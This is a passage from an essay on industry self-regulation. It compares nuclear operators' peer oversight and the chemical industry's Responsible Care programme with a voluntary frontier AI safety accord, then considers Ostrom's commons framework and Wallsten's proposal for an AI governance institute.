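Operators also had a financial reason to watch each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all of them must contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. As an invented example, suppose 50 operators would share damage of 1,000 equally, and one of them raises the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point by skimping on safety. This adds 10 to the expected damage, or 0.2 for each operator, so the other 49 have a reason to object. But the careless operator also bears only 0.2, so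 if skimping saves it 1, it will continue unless the others can punish it. With only five operators, each would bear 2, which is more than the operator saves. Shared liability therefore encourages operators to monitor each other, but a large group also needs a way to punish.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry had a similar reputation problem. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most of the public did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

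King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes a programme of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 recommended practices. Companies had to run programmes to reduce waste but chose their own targets, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled any. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was one reason for this restraint, because it often limits the penalties that rivals can impose on each other.

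To find out whether members improved faster than other companies, King and Lenox used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. The facilities belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of a fairly mild one. For each facility they then calculated

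relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions,

where the expected figure came from the facility's size, its sector and the year. This avoided treating a plant as badly run just because it was large or made an unusually dirty product.

Members tended to be larger and better known than other companies, and their emissions were higher than expected. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership led to faster improvement. They concluded that opportunism can overcome informal pressure, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. An earlier Australian study, Gunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), also found collective action problems in the programme.

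The result could be due to adverse selection, where poor performers join to improve their image, or moral hazard, where companies do less than they promised because nobody checks. A shared code can make both problems worse by making good and bad companies look alike. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) adds a third problem, free riding, which is possible because the whole industry shares the consequences when self-regulation fails.

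Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture. The data also measured routine pollution, not the risk of a rare disaster, which is closer to the main concern about frontier AI. The programme has also changed since then. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said it had a new management system and outside verification of a mandatory security programme. The findings therefore apply best to the early version, which had neither outside checks nor penalties in practice.

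### How does frontier AI compare?

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies, to 1996 | Frontier developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for each other's accidents | Yes, by law | No | No |
| Regulator behind the scheme | The NRC, which could close a plant | Environmental regulators, who did not enforce the codes | None for the White House accord; the EU and some states enforce their own laws |
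| Who checks compliance | Teams from INPO and other operators | The company itself | An auditor chosen by the company |
| Penalty | Bad grade, higher insurance costs, referral to the NRC, expulsion | Mostly embarrassment; no expulsions | None in the accord |
| Competition between members | Little | Substantial | Intense |
| Measures of safety | Several, including unplanned shutdowns | Toxic emissions | None that the industry has agreed on |

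Frontier developers share some of the reputational risk that drove the other two industries to act. Nash, who has compared the codes of American trade associations, notes that these codes arose in industries people saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves. Americans already distrust AI companies in general. But a developer may gain customers when a rival has an accident, whereas a nuclear operator could not easily take over another's customers.

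Frontier developers have less reason to watch each other because the law does not make them pay for each other's accidents. A legislature could require every frontier developer to contribute to a common fund after a disaster. With so few developers, each would bear a large share of the cost, which would help discourage carelessness. The fund would do little if the damage exceeded what the companies could pay, or if most of it fell on people who could not prove which model had harmed them.

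In nuclear power, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body with detailed knowledge of the plants, could report a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close it. AI regulators have more power than they did a year ago, but neither the European Commission nor California fills the Commission's role in that arrangement. If a company's board ignores an auditor's warning, the White House accord gives the auditor no one else to report to.

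Expulsion matters only if membership is valuable, as it was for INPO's members, who needed insurance. A frontier developer expelled from an AI safety scheme could carry on as before unless insurers, cloud providers or government buyers required membership, which they could do through their contracts. But an agreement among competing developers to exclude a rival would raise questions under competition law.

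Competition may be the hardest difference to overcome. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were local monopolies, and state commissions set their prices, so spending more on safety rarely lost them customers. They could also share what they learned without helping a rival. Frontier developers compete over the knowledge that a joint inspection would reveal, so in this respect they are more like the chemical companies than the nuclear operators.

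Developers also lack an agreed measure of safety. INPO could compare plants by unplanned shutdowns, and King and Lenox could compare factories by emissions. An AI model may pass every test and still have a dangerous capability that nobody tested for. The number of reported incidents is a poor substitute, because a developer that looks harder will find more, as Anthropic did when it searched its own records in 2026.

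Together, the conditions suggest that the accord is closer to the early Responsible Care programme than to INPO, though developers might still learn useful methods from each other. King and Lenox cite a study of 16 chemical facilities by Nash and Howard (1995), which found that Responsible Care most influenced companies that already had some environmental programme. The accord may likewise influence careful developers more than careless ones.

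### Is frontier AI too unlike a fishery?

Critics can object that Ostrom's best evidence comes from small communities whose members knew each other and depended on the same resource. Frontier developers operate worldwide, and a careless one may harm people it has never dealt with. What resource the developers share is also unclear. Public trust is one candidate, but preserving the industry's reputation is different from preventing a disaster.

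*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* gives three reasons to learn from small cases: many local and global problems are alike in substance, their underlying logic is similar, and a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines local cooperation. These reasons are fairly persuasive for problems such as free riding, which can arise between two villages or two countries, but weaker for methods that depend on people meeting often and seeing what their neighbours do.

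The objection also weakens the eight principles more than the framework. The principles are claims about what helps shared resources last, and they may not hold where conditions differ. The framework is only a set of questions about who takes part and under which rules, and an analyst can ask them about a bank, a hospital or an AI company.

A related objection is that the framework barely addresses unequal power. Irrigators who make rules for their own canal will suffer if the rules are bad, but people who could lose their jobs or lives because of an AI model have no part in the decision to release it. An analyst can record their exclusion as a boundary rule and identify who could change it, but can't use the framework to show that they should be included. In 2010, Floriane Clement proposed adding the wider political and economic context, and the ways people talk about an issue, to the factors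 that analysts examine. That would help analysts ask who benefits from describing an AI race as inevitable, but they would still need a moral argument to decide who should take part.

The nuclear and chemical cases suggest a testable prediction, despite some critics' complaint that the framework describes more than it predicts. The prediction is that a voluntary AI scheme with no outside checks or penalties will not make its members improve faster than comparable companies. To test it, researchers would need a measure of safety that developers could not easily manipulate, data from before and after the scheme began, and some developers outside it. They do not yet have a satisfactory version of any of these. Six signatories would also be a very small sample compared with the 1,500 companies that King and Lenox studied.

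### Does AI governance need its own vocabulary?

In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, a paper for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten (2026) argues that people who debate AI governance lack the concepts to do it well. He notes that "AI safety" has at least four meanings: making systems pursue the goals their designers intended, testing them for dangerous capabilities, making products reliable, and designing institutions to govern frontier development. People at a summit can therefore agree that safety matters while having different problems in mind.

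Wallsten compares this with the early nuclear age. From 1948, researchers at RAND and elsewhere spent about fifteen years developing ideas such as second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Governments later used these ideas to negotiate arms control. Wallsten acknowledges that the ideas might have emerged without RAND, and that its analysts assumed too readily that people behave rationally, with disastrous results in Vietnam. He also warns that nuclear strategists had two main rivals to consider, while AI involves many governments and companies.

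Wallsten proposes an independent institute with about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year. It would build models of competition, prepare scenarios for regulators, investigate governance failures and assess whether developers' safety frameworks change their behaviour. AI companies could provide most of its $250 million endowment but could not withdraw the money, and donors would have no seats on the board. To spend $12 million a year indefinitely, the institute would have to earn 4.8 per cent on that endowment, and more if its costs rose with inflation.

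Wallsten considers several objections to the institute. Governments could adapt methods from aviation or arms control instead. Several institutions might do better than one, an idea he connects with Ostrom's work on polycentric governance. AI may also pose no single well-defined problem for an institute to solve. He replies that separate bodies need shared concepts to work together, and that $12 million a year is a small price if the research proves necessary. The first reply is stronger, because a low price does not show that this institute would produce better ideas than existing researchers given the same money.

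His claim that the institute would not need access to developers' models or training data is only partly convincing. Scholars can study incentives from outside, as nuclear strategists could study deterrence without handling uranium. But an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's internal records. Without a right to see such records, an institute that investigates failures would have to rely on what the company chose to release.

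Ostrom's framework already provides part of the vocabulary that Wallsten wants. Shackelford says it was originally created because fields lacked shared terms. Using its terms, a lawyer and an engineer can agree that an embedded evaluator has access to information but no authority to stop a release. The terms are less useful for deciding whether a slowdown by the United States and China would be stable, because that also depends on what each side can see and what it gains by cheating. To answer that question, researchers also need game theory and reliable verification methods.
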